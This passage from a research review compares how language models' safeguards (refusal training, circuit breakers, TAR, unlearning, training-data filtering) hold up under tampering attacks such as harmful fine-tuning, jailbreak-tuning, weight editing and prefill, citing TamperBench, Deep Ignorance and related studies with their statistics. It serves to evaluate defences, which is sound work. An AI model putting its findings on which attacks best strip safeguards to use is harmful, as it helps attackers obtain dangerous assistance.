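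### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

Comparing three models can show that a reversal is possible, but not how common reversals are. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Each model faced nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful material in different ways, and two fine-tune it on harmless text, as a well-meaning customer might. The last changes the numbers that represent the request inside the model, without changing the weights.

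Fine-tuning can fail just because the training settings are poor, and the best settings differ between models, so using the same settings for every model could make one look safer only because they suited it badly. To reduce this problem, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for every pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using a search program to adjust the settings from trial to trial. They didn't do this for the attack that doesn't change the weights, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack.

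From each set of trials, the researchers kept the most harmful result, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, an attack could count as a success even if it had ruined the model's knowledge and reasoning.

Their measure is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines willingness with quality. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The score for one answer is

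(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

where refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. A refusal scores 0, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer scores 1. This is not an attack success rate, so a score of 0.8 should not be read as success on 80% of requests.

At least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under each model's worst attack, and between 0.82 and 0.85 on average across the malicious attacks.

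Tampering mostly narrows the gaps between the models' scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it was already answering many harmful requests, and it ended at 0.90. It was still among the worst models, but a similar-sized model that had started at 0.1 would have ended at most 0.04 below it. Each worst-case score is the highest of more than 300 trials, so luck in the search could move a model several places within such a narrow range.

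The choice of attack also matters. For 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to respond to a particular jailbreak and then uses that jailbreak on it. Testing only one attack would have underestimated the risk for some models and not for others, and the resulting ranking could have depended more on the choice of attack than on the models' robustness.

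In a smaller check by Hossain and colleagues, two larger models were no better protected than their 8B versions. After one type of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. After jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89.

### What remains of an order

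Some differences do survive tampering. They show up best when Hossain and colleagues compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the finished model that the developer made from it through further training. They scored the answers a second time with a small judge model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores. This judge gave lower scores overall and spread the models out more, so part of the tight clustering comes from the main judge. Its averages over the malicious attacks were:

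| Model family and size | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the finished model is less harmful than its base model in all four Qwen sizes and more harmful in all three Llama sizes. The main judge's scores show the same two patterns, with smaller gaps. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84, and their worst-case scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89.

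The components of the score help explain the difference between the families. After tampering, Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of harmful requests, while its base model refused 9%. Qwen3-4B's answers were also a little less specific and convincing. When these averages are put into the formula, refusals account for roughly 60% of the gap and answer quality for the rest. At 8B, the difference in refusals almost disappears.

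The two Llama 3 8B models each refused 10% of the time, but the finished model wrote slightly better answers when it complied. Training the model to follow instructions seems to have made it more useful to an attacker once its refusals were mostly gone.

Low ability can look like resistance in the same way. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on the main judge's scale and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although both rarely refused requests (12% and 10% of the time). The small model scored lower mainly because it wrote worse answers. A buyer who wants tamper resistance should not count the lower score in its favour, since damaging a capable model could make its answers equally bad.

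### Defences that resist jailbreaks

Developers can add defences to ordinary refusal training, and some perform well in chat tests. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse while researchers disturb its activations. ReFAT, a related method, trains the model while simulating the removal of refusal.

None of these defences made much difference in TamperBench. After malicious tampering, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of harmful requests, and the defended versions refused about 9% to 13%.

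A fourth method, CRL, has been tested at both tiers. CRL trains a model to represent harmful requests so similarly that it struggles to answer any of them in detail. When Hossain and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding an optimised string to the user's message, CRL reduced the attack success rate from 15% to 5%. After tampering, however, the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it. The two tests used slightly different Llama models, but CRL's advantage against the message attack clearly did not extend to tampering.

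CRL did help a little when the fine-tuning text was harmless. The defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. This may matter to a company that wants to adapt a model for its customers without accidentally weakening its refusals.

An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* described Triplet (an earlier name for CRL) as a leading defence. The 2026 conference version drops that claim and concludes that defences of this kind largely fail.

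### Defences built against tampering

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) defends directly against fine-tuning attacks. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still refuses. In TamperBench, TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five defended versions. After tampering, the TAR version refused 38% of harmful requests, almost four times as many as the undefended version.

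Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Random guessing would score about 0.10, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. Some of the drop occurred because the model often failed to answer with a letter as instructed. When a judge model accepted answers in any format, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the undefended model's score.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, mostly using the settings each defence's inventors recommended. Four of the defences, including CRL, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

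Defences can do much better against a weak attacker. Booster, which tries to limit how much a model learns from harmful examples, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the researchers tuned the defence and restricted the attack to short training with few harmful examples. At full strength, the same type of attack scored at least 0.82 on every model defended with Booster or TAR. A developer who tested only the restricted attack could honestly report a large improvement that would disappear under a stronger one.

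Kuo and colleagues tested whether defences against fine-tuning also stop weight editing. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR and with SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. They then measured attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, before and after editing.

| Test set | Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
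| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 33% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 26% |

The order of the SEAM and TAR models reverses after editing on all three sets. Their original order meant little on AdvBench and BeaverTails, where they started within 4 points of each other. On HarmBench, however, the SEAM model was 28 points safer than the TAR model before editing and 60 points less safe afterwards. The undefended model also looked safer than the TAR model before editing and was less safe afterwards, so two of the three pairs reversed.

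The size of the second gap is uncertain because the paper reports TAR's attack success rate on HarmBench after editing as 33% in one table and 77% in another. The order is the same with either number, but at 77% TAR is only 16 points ahead of SEAM.

That table also shows that the reversal depends on the attack budget. The headline rates count a request as a success if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. With a single edit, chosen on separate requests, the success rates on HarmBench were 8% for SEAM and 40% for TAR, so the original order held. With five edits, the rates were 90% and 56%. On the other two sets, one edit was enough to reverse the order.

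TAR's advantage also varied between models. On Gemma-3-1B, a much smaller model from Google, editing succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests with TAR and 80% with SEAM, compared with 26% and 73% on the Llama model. TAR again greatly reduced the Llama model's ability. Its score on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, was 68.0% with no defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Editing the undefended model lowered its score only to 67.0%.

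Fine-tuning and editing both attack a model's weights, but a model that resists one may not resist the other. Kuo and colleagues built a defence called ART that simulates editing during training. On the Llama model, ART alone lowered the success rate of editing by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR, another defence, lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points. With both defences, fine-tuning still succeeded on 43.0% of BeaverTails requests and editing on 67.0%, so the model remained easy to misuse.

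All these defences aim to preserve refusal and leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Methods that remove the knowledge need separate tests.

### Closed models with fine-tuning services

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked closed models through the fine-tuning services that OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in July 2025. They ran full tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and partial tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used StrongREJECT to score responses to 60 harmful requests.

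For comparison, the study also tested three well-known types of jailbreak through chat. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 under these attacks, and the other models scored below 0.5. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning produced scores of at least 0.8, and close to the maximum on many models. The true gap between the tiers is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers ran each chat attack only once per request, although the inventors of two of the attacks recommend repeated attempts.

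Whether the models kept their order depended on the fine-tuning attack. Murphy and colleagues observe that plain fine-tuning on harmful examples left the models' scores spread out, while jailbreak-tuning often brought them close together. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after plain harmful fine-tuning and at least 0.7 when the researchers added a simple style instruction to the training examples and the test requests. A tester who used only plain fine-tuning could publish a ranking with clear gaps between models that a better attack would close.

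Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most vulnerable model under chat attacks and was more susceptible to jailbreak-tuning than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the results for Google's models show no sign of a reversal. But when the researchers increased the share of harmful examples in the training data, scores rose by around 50 points out of 100 for the older model and by only 10 to 20 points for the newer one, which was already near the top of the scale. Part of the difference between the two models was therefore how much harmful training it took to break them.

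Differences in how providers screen training data further complicate the comparison. OpenAI and Amazon checked customers' training examples for harmful content, while Google's Vertex AI service did not. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used the same share of harmful examples for all models in the main tests. A real attacker would instead use as large a share as each service's screening allowed, so the resulting ranking would depend on the services as much as on the models.

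Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary messages tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. This correlation is between attacks, so it helps predict which jailbreak is likely to be most dangerous for a given model. It isn't evidence that chat rankings of models carry over to fine-tuning, so a buyer can't use it to predict which of two models will resist fine-tuning better.

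FAR.AI researchers worked on this study, on TamperBench and on the comparison of edited models, and two of the three use the same scoring method. The three sets of results agree, but they are less independent than results from three unrelated teams would be.

### Newer models

The closed models in the 2025 study are now well behind the best available, and no equally broad comparison has replaced it. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) notes that the most capable frontier models are not yet available for unrestricted fine-tuning. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Outsiders can measure how robust these models are to chat attacks, but have no comparable way to do so for fine-tuning.

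In more recent work on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a very small amount of training made GPT-OSS-20B more permissive in every category of SORRY-Bench, including kinds of harm the training had not mentioned. According to TechInformed, the company's researchers tested fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A press report reposted on longform.social gives Microsoft's figures for GPT-OSS-20B as 13% before the training and 93% after.

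GPT-OSS-20B ranked first of 32 models in Huawei's tests of chat and prefill attacks. A rate of 93% means that little of whatever protected it in those tests remains, but this does not by itself show that the ranking reversed, because the models ranked below it may have reached rates just as high.

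## Comparing safeguards that remove knowledge

Developers can try to make a model that lacks dangerous knowledge instead of training one to refuse, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains little.

### Unlearning, filtering and a test for both

Unlearning means training a finished model further until it does badly on a chosen subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, while trying to leave its other abilities intact. Filtering means removing documents about the subject from the training text before training starts, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning takes much less compute, because filtering only helps a model that is trained from scratch.

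Researchers usually test both approaches with multiple-choice questions rather than harmful requests. The most common test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right by chance. Accuracy on this test is not an attack success rate, but lower is again safer. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

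accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

If a model guesses at random on four-choice questions it can't answer, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and 34% to knowing 12%. This is only a rough guide, since models rarely guess at random. A model also scores close to 25% if the unlearning has damaged it so badly that it can't answer anything, so researchers need to test its general abilities too.

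### Eight unlearning methods on one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each resulting model in 11 ways. Five were input attacks, which add text to the question and require only a chat window to send. The researchers used the same text for every question so that it could not simply push the model towards one particular answer. The other six were tampering attacks, of which two changed the model's activations, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

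TAR and representation rerouting (RR) also appeared in the refusal tests. RR is the circuit-breaker method, applied here to biology. RMU disrupts the model's activations when it processes dangerous text, and RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training. GradDiff trains the model to predict dangerous text badly and other text well.

For each method, the researchers saved eight versions during training and reported the one with the highest unlearning score:

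unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

A score of 1 means the model does no better than chance on WMDP-Bio and has lost no general ability. The original model scores 0. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on MT-Bench, which grades written answers.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Rank | Best tampering attack | Rank | Unlearning score |
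|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.17 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.66 | 6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.09 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.64 | 3= | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 6 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.84 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.71 | 8 | 0.95 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 8 | 0.64 | 3= | 0.73 |
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | | 0.71 | | 0.00 |

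RR has the best unlearning score and is second safest under input attacks, but falls to sixth under tampering. ELM has the lowest accuracy before any attack, but after tampering it reaches 0.71, the same as the tampered original model.

Che and colleagues studied how the attacks relate to one another and whether tampering can bound the success of input attacks, but they did not count reversals. In their table, 16 of the 28 pairs reverse order between input attacks and tampering, 11 keep their order, and one ties under tampering. Kendall's tau is (11 − 16)/28, or about −0.18, so the two rankings are weakly negatively correlated.

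GradDiff and TAR arguably don't belong in the comparison, because the models they produced could barely write fluent text. Those models scored 0.13 and 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Excluding the two methods leaves 15 pairs, of which 9 reverse order, 5 keep the same order and 1 ties.

These counts overstate the reversals. On a test with 1,273 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.013 from the choice of questions alone, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance. Only 15 of the 28 pairs are at least 0.03 apart at both tiers, and 5 of those reverse. Without GradDiff and TAR, 7 such pairs are left and 2 of them reverse. Both involve RMU, which ranks below RR and RepNoise under input attacks and above them under tampering.

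Tampering took little effort. According to the paper's main text, no fine-tuning attack ran for more than 16 steps, although its appendix lists a few of up to 50. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, but the TAR model could hardly write, so it would be of little use to anyone, including an attacker.

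### Later tests of unlearning

RMU's good result may not survive a better attack. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned 11 of the resulting models to bring the knowledge back. Five of the methods had lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy without wrecking the model:

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
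|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 0.269 | 0.687 |
| RMU | 0.329 | 0.694 |
| SimNPO | 0.502 | 0.697 |
| NPO | 0.529 | 0.694 |
| DPO | 0.641 | 0.698 |

The original model scored 0.698. The best and worst of the five were 37 points apart before fine-tuning and about one point apart afterwards, which is less than the noise. RMU reached 0.694 here but only 0.57 in the earlier study, so its second place there could reflect a fine-tuning attack that was poorly suited to breaking RMU. This is only a suspicion, because the two studies used different Llama models and may have applied RMU differently.

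Three other methods destroyed much of the models' general knowledge along with the biology. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio stayed between 24% and 28% after fine-tuning, but accuracy on general knowledge was also close to 25%. A table that listed only WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attack would have ranked these three broken models as the most robust. The last three methods had barely changed the model.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by attacking each with a range of training settings. Some methods slowed the attack under some settings, but none prevented it when the attacker tried a wide enough range.

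An attack can also be too weak to change the ranking. *RepSelect* (2026), which introduces a newer unlearning method, includes an attack designed to exploit knowledge of the defence. That attack recovered little from any of the models tested, and the methods ranked the same as with no attack. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered more. The studies together suggest that a weak attack preserves the ranking of unlearning methods, a moderate one changes it, and a thorough one leaves almost no difference between them. Nobody has yet shown this by gradually strengthening one attack on one set of models.

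### Filtering the training text

Filtering may show the opposite reversal, looking slightly weaker in chat but being stronger after fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The researchers came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

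The researchers' strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and this eliminated 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage of training, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, to a model trained on unfiltered text.

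O'Brien and colleagues didn't rely on the standard WMDP-Bio test, because a model can do well on it with little knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a second test that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

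| | Multiple choice without guessable questions | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |

The filtered models stayed well above chance on the first test but dropped to chance on the second. General knowledge was about the same with and without filtering.

With chat access, neither filtering nor circuit breaking was safer on every test. The circuit-broken models were slightly safer on the multiple-choice questions and when the attacker put solved example questions in the prompt. The filtered models were slightly safer when the answer options were hidden and, on average, against attacks that used an optimised string of characters.

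Fine-tuning showed a much clearer difference between the filtered and circuit-broken models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, more than ten times as much as the circuit-broken models withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

On the multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking leads in chat and filtering leads after fine-tuning. With the options hidden, filtering leads at both tiers and the ranking doesn't reverse. Circuit breaking's multiple-choice lead in chat was also small, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the size of the difference after fine-tuning might suggest. When the researchers tampered with activations instead of weights, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better than filtering on the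 multiple-choice questions.

The 305 million tokens are a small amount of text, less than 0.1% of the models' training data, and the four fine-tuning runs together took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

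Filtering may also work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text from its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can learn to comply with harmful requests from almost any text.

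### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

An attacker can sometimes supply the knowledge a model lacks by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well, which shows that the filtered models could use facts they had never learned in training.

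Circuit breaking resisted this attack better. Models with this defence often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining it with filtering protected against both this attack and ordinary fine-tuning. But no defence or combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

For a buyer, these results are a more practical reason to consider access than the small reversal on multiple-choice questions. If people can only chat with a model, but it can search the web or read uploaded papers, circuit breaking protects against misuse of that material, which filtering misses. Filtering lasts longer when people can download and fine-tune the model. The researchers add that an attacker who can already find the right paper may not gain much from having a model read it.

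### A retest of the filtered models

In October 2026, a second group, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, challenged the claim that filtering makes fine-tuning harder. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* retested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, but training is faster from some of them than from others. The group therefore argues that a model may be slow to learn a subject because of how its weights are scaled, and not because it lacks knowledge of that subject.

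They rescaled part of each model's weights without changing its answers, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on the training questions and on held-out questions.

| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for speed | 69.3% | 54.0% |
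| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow it down | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's advantage. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it score below the original filtered model on the held-back questions, but by less than the variation between runs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were scaled.

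That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. An attacker would have reason to speed up a model but not to slow one down, so the first and third rows matter more than the second and fourth. On the held-back questions, which test knowledge better, the filtered model was almost 15 points behind the unfiltered one without rescaling and still 6 points behind when sped up. More than half of the advantage disappeared, but perhaps not all of it. Even the remaining 6 points are uncertain, because there were only three runs.

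The retest was also much shorter than the original attack and didn't include the circuit-broken models, so it doesn't establish whether filtering still beats circuit breaking after fine-tuning. It does show that a comparison at this tier should let the attacker prepare each model's weights before training begins.

### Filtering and unlearning compared in smaller models

Several groups have compared the two approaches on harmless subjects, which lets them train many small models and measure how much fine-tuning each can withstand. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, and found filtering about ten times more robust to fine-tuning than RMU. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. At the largest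 size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 as much computation to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about 1/30 as much to match the document-filtered model's.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and suppressed medical knowledge during training. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model to predict medical text badly. For comparison, they applied RMU to a filtered model after training.

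Their results for models with about 1 billion parameters show a reversal in ranking between two measures. The first column gives the increase in loss on medical questions relative to an unfiltered model. Loss rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers, so a larger increase suggests that the safeguard worked better. The second column gives the number of medical tokens of fine-tuning the model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one.

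| Safeguard | Increase in loss before fine-tuning | Rank | Tokens needed to recover | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1 | 0.15 million | 3 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2 | 2.09 million | 1 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 3 | 0.23 million | 2 |
| Document filtering alone | 1.27 | 4 | 0.10 million | 4 |

RMU looks best before fine-tuning, but suppression during training takes almost 14 times as many tokens to undo. Two of the six pairs of safeguards switch order after fine-tuning, and both include RMU. The same comparison gives no reversals in the smallest models, which have 113 million parameters, one at 224 million and two at 521 million. The reversal at 224 million is nearly a tie, but the gap between RMU and suppression widens steadily as models get larger.

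The first column involves no attack, so this compares ordinary use with fine-tuning rather than two attackers. The advantage of suppression also depends on how long the attacker fine-tunes. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models, the suppressed models ended up level with the token-filtered ones on medical questions.

Filtering also slows recovery in other kinds of model, but does not prevent it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models required more computation.

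## Checking whether a reversal comes from the measurement

Two models can swap ranks in a table even when their true attack success rates keep the same order. FAR.AI's study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, contains some of the clearest reversals so far and enough detail to check them, but several fail the check.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the requests an attacker might make. If n requests are drawn at random and a share p of them succeed, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, called the standard error, is

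√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the models were equally robust, chance would produce a gap of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time.

On the 179 ClearHarm requests, GLM-4.7's rate of 15.6% without prefill has a standard error of 2.7 points, and its 73.7% under the best prefill strategy has one of 3.3 points. The same calculation for the four reversed pairs gives:

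| Reversed pair | Gap without prefill | In standard errors | Gap with prefill | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 | 15.1 points | 5.4 | 16.8 points | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct and GLM-4.7 | 10.1 points | 3.1 | 13.4 points | 3.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7 | 7.8 points | 2.3 | 17.9 points | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.0 points | 2.8 | 3.4 points | 1.0 |

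In three of the four reversals, the gap between the two models exceeds two standard errors at both tiers. The fourth doesn't, because GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct are too close under prefill. A gap of that size would need about 700 requests to reach two standard errors.

All three reversals that pass involve GLM-4.7, so they are not fully independent. If the test made GLM-4.7 look safer under prefill than it is, all three would be wrong. The Kimi result could also be due to chance, since a gap like that will sometimes appear when 15 pairs are compared.

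The formula treats the two models' results as independent, although both models faced the same requests. A paired analysis is usually more precise, because a request that is hard to get past one model is often hard to get past the other. In the revised version of *SoK*, a review and large test of chat attacks, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 requests at random from their set of 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every rate on that draw. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Anyone with the results for each request can do the same for a pair of models.

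Reporting only the best of many strategies biases the success rate upward, and the standard error doesn't account for this. If 23 strategies each had a true success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best score on 179 requests would average about 57% by luck alone. The bias is smaller when one strategy is clearly ahead of the rest, so it can differ between models. A tester can avoid it by choosing the best strategy on half of the requests and measuring its success rate on the other half.

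Testing more requests reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for poorly chosen requests or the judge's mistakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises earlier work for not identifying which weaknesses in the evidence more data would fix.

### A second set of requests

FAR.AI's researchers repeated the whole experiment on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, which is both a set of requests and a scoring method. ClearHarm is mostly about weapons capable of mass casualties, while StrongREJECT's requests also cover disinformation, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime and sexual content.

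| Model | Without prefill | Best prefill strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 4.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.8% | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.1% | 72.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 13.4% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 66.8% |

Six of the 15 pairs reverse on StrongREJECT, compared with four on ClearHarm. Only one pair, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GLM-4.7, reverses on both sets. The gap between them on StrongREJECT is 2.8 standard errors without prefill and 2.9 with it, so this reversal passes the sampling check twice.

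DeepSeek-R1 is involved in four of the six reversals. On ClearHarm, it is the least safe model both with and without prefill. On StrongREJECT, it is still the least safe without prefill but the second safest with prefill. Of its four reversals, only the one with Qwen3-Next Instruct has a gap between the two models of more than two standard errors at both tiers.

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking also clearly reverse order on StrongREJECT. On ClearHarm, they tied in chat without prefill because there were too few harmful answers to separate them, but Qwen3-Next Thinking was far ahead with prefill. The two sets therefore don't contradict each other about this pair.

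A ranking on weapons requests and a ranking on a broad mixture of requests are separate claims, and neither set of requests is correct in general. A buyer should prefer the set that matches the misuse they worry about. Any claim that two models reverse in rank should therefore come with a description of the requests used.

Some requests shouldn't be in a test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in a well-known set asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the set's political category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. On a set like this, a model that refuses everything ranks above one that applies the policy correctly. A prefill can then appear to reverse the ranking merely by stopping the first model from refusing harmless requests.

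### Disagreement between judges

FAR.AI's researchers counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed, but they also published each judge's results separately. Even without a prefill attack, which model looks safer depends on the judge. If a request counts as a success when any of the 115 attempts worked, the success rates under GPT-OSS-Safeguard are 11.2% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 28.5% for GLM-4.7. Under Qwen3Guard, they are 69.8% and 29.1%.

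The disagreement reaches the one reversal that appeared on both sets of requests. These are the ClearHarm rates for that pair, measured as in the original comparison with five attempts per strategy:

| Judge | Qwen3-Next Instruct, no prefill | GLM-4.7, no prefill | Qwen3-Next Instruct, best prefill | GLM-4.7, best prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% | 23.5% | 88.8% | 84.4% |
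| Qwen3Guard | 69.8% | 24.6% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Both must agree | 5.6% | 15.6% | 87.2% | 73.7% |

The reversal is clear only when both judges have to agree. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, the ranking still reverses, but the gap under prefill shrinks to 4.4 points, only 1.2 standard errors. With Qwen3Guard alone, the ranking does not reverse, because GLM-4.7 is safer in both conditions. The results on StrongREJECT follow the same pattern.

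Across all six models on ClearHarm, five pairs reverse when GPT-OSS-Safeguard is the judge and three when Qwen3Guard is. Only GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, the pair that failed the sampling check, reverse under both judges and under the combined rule.

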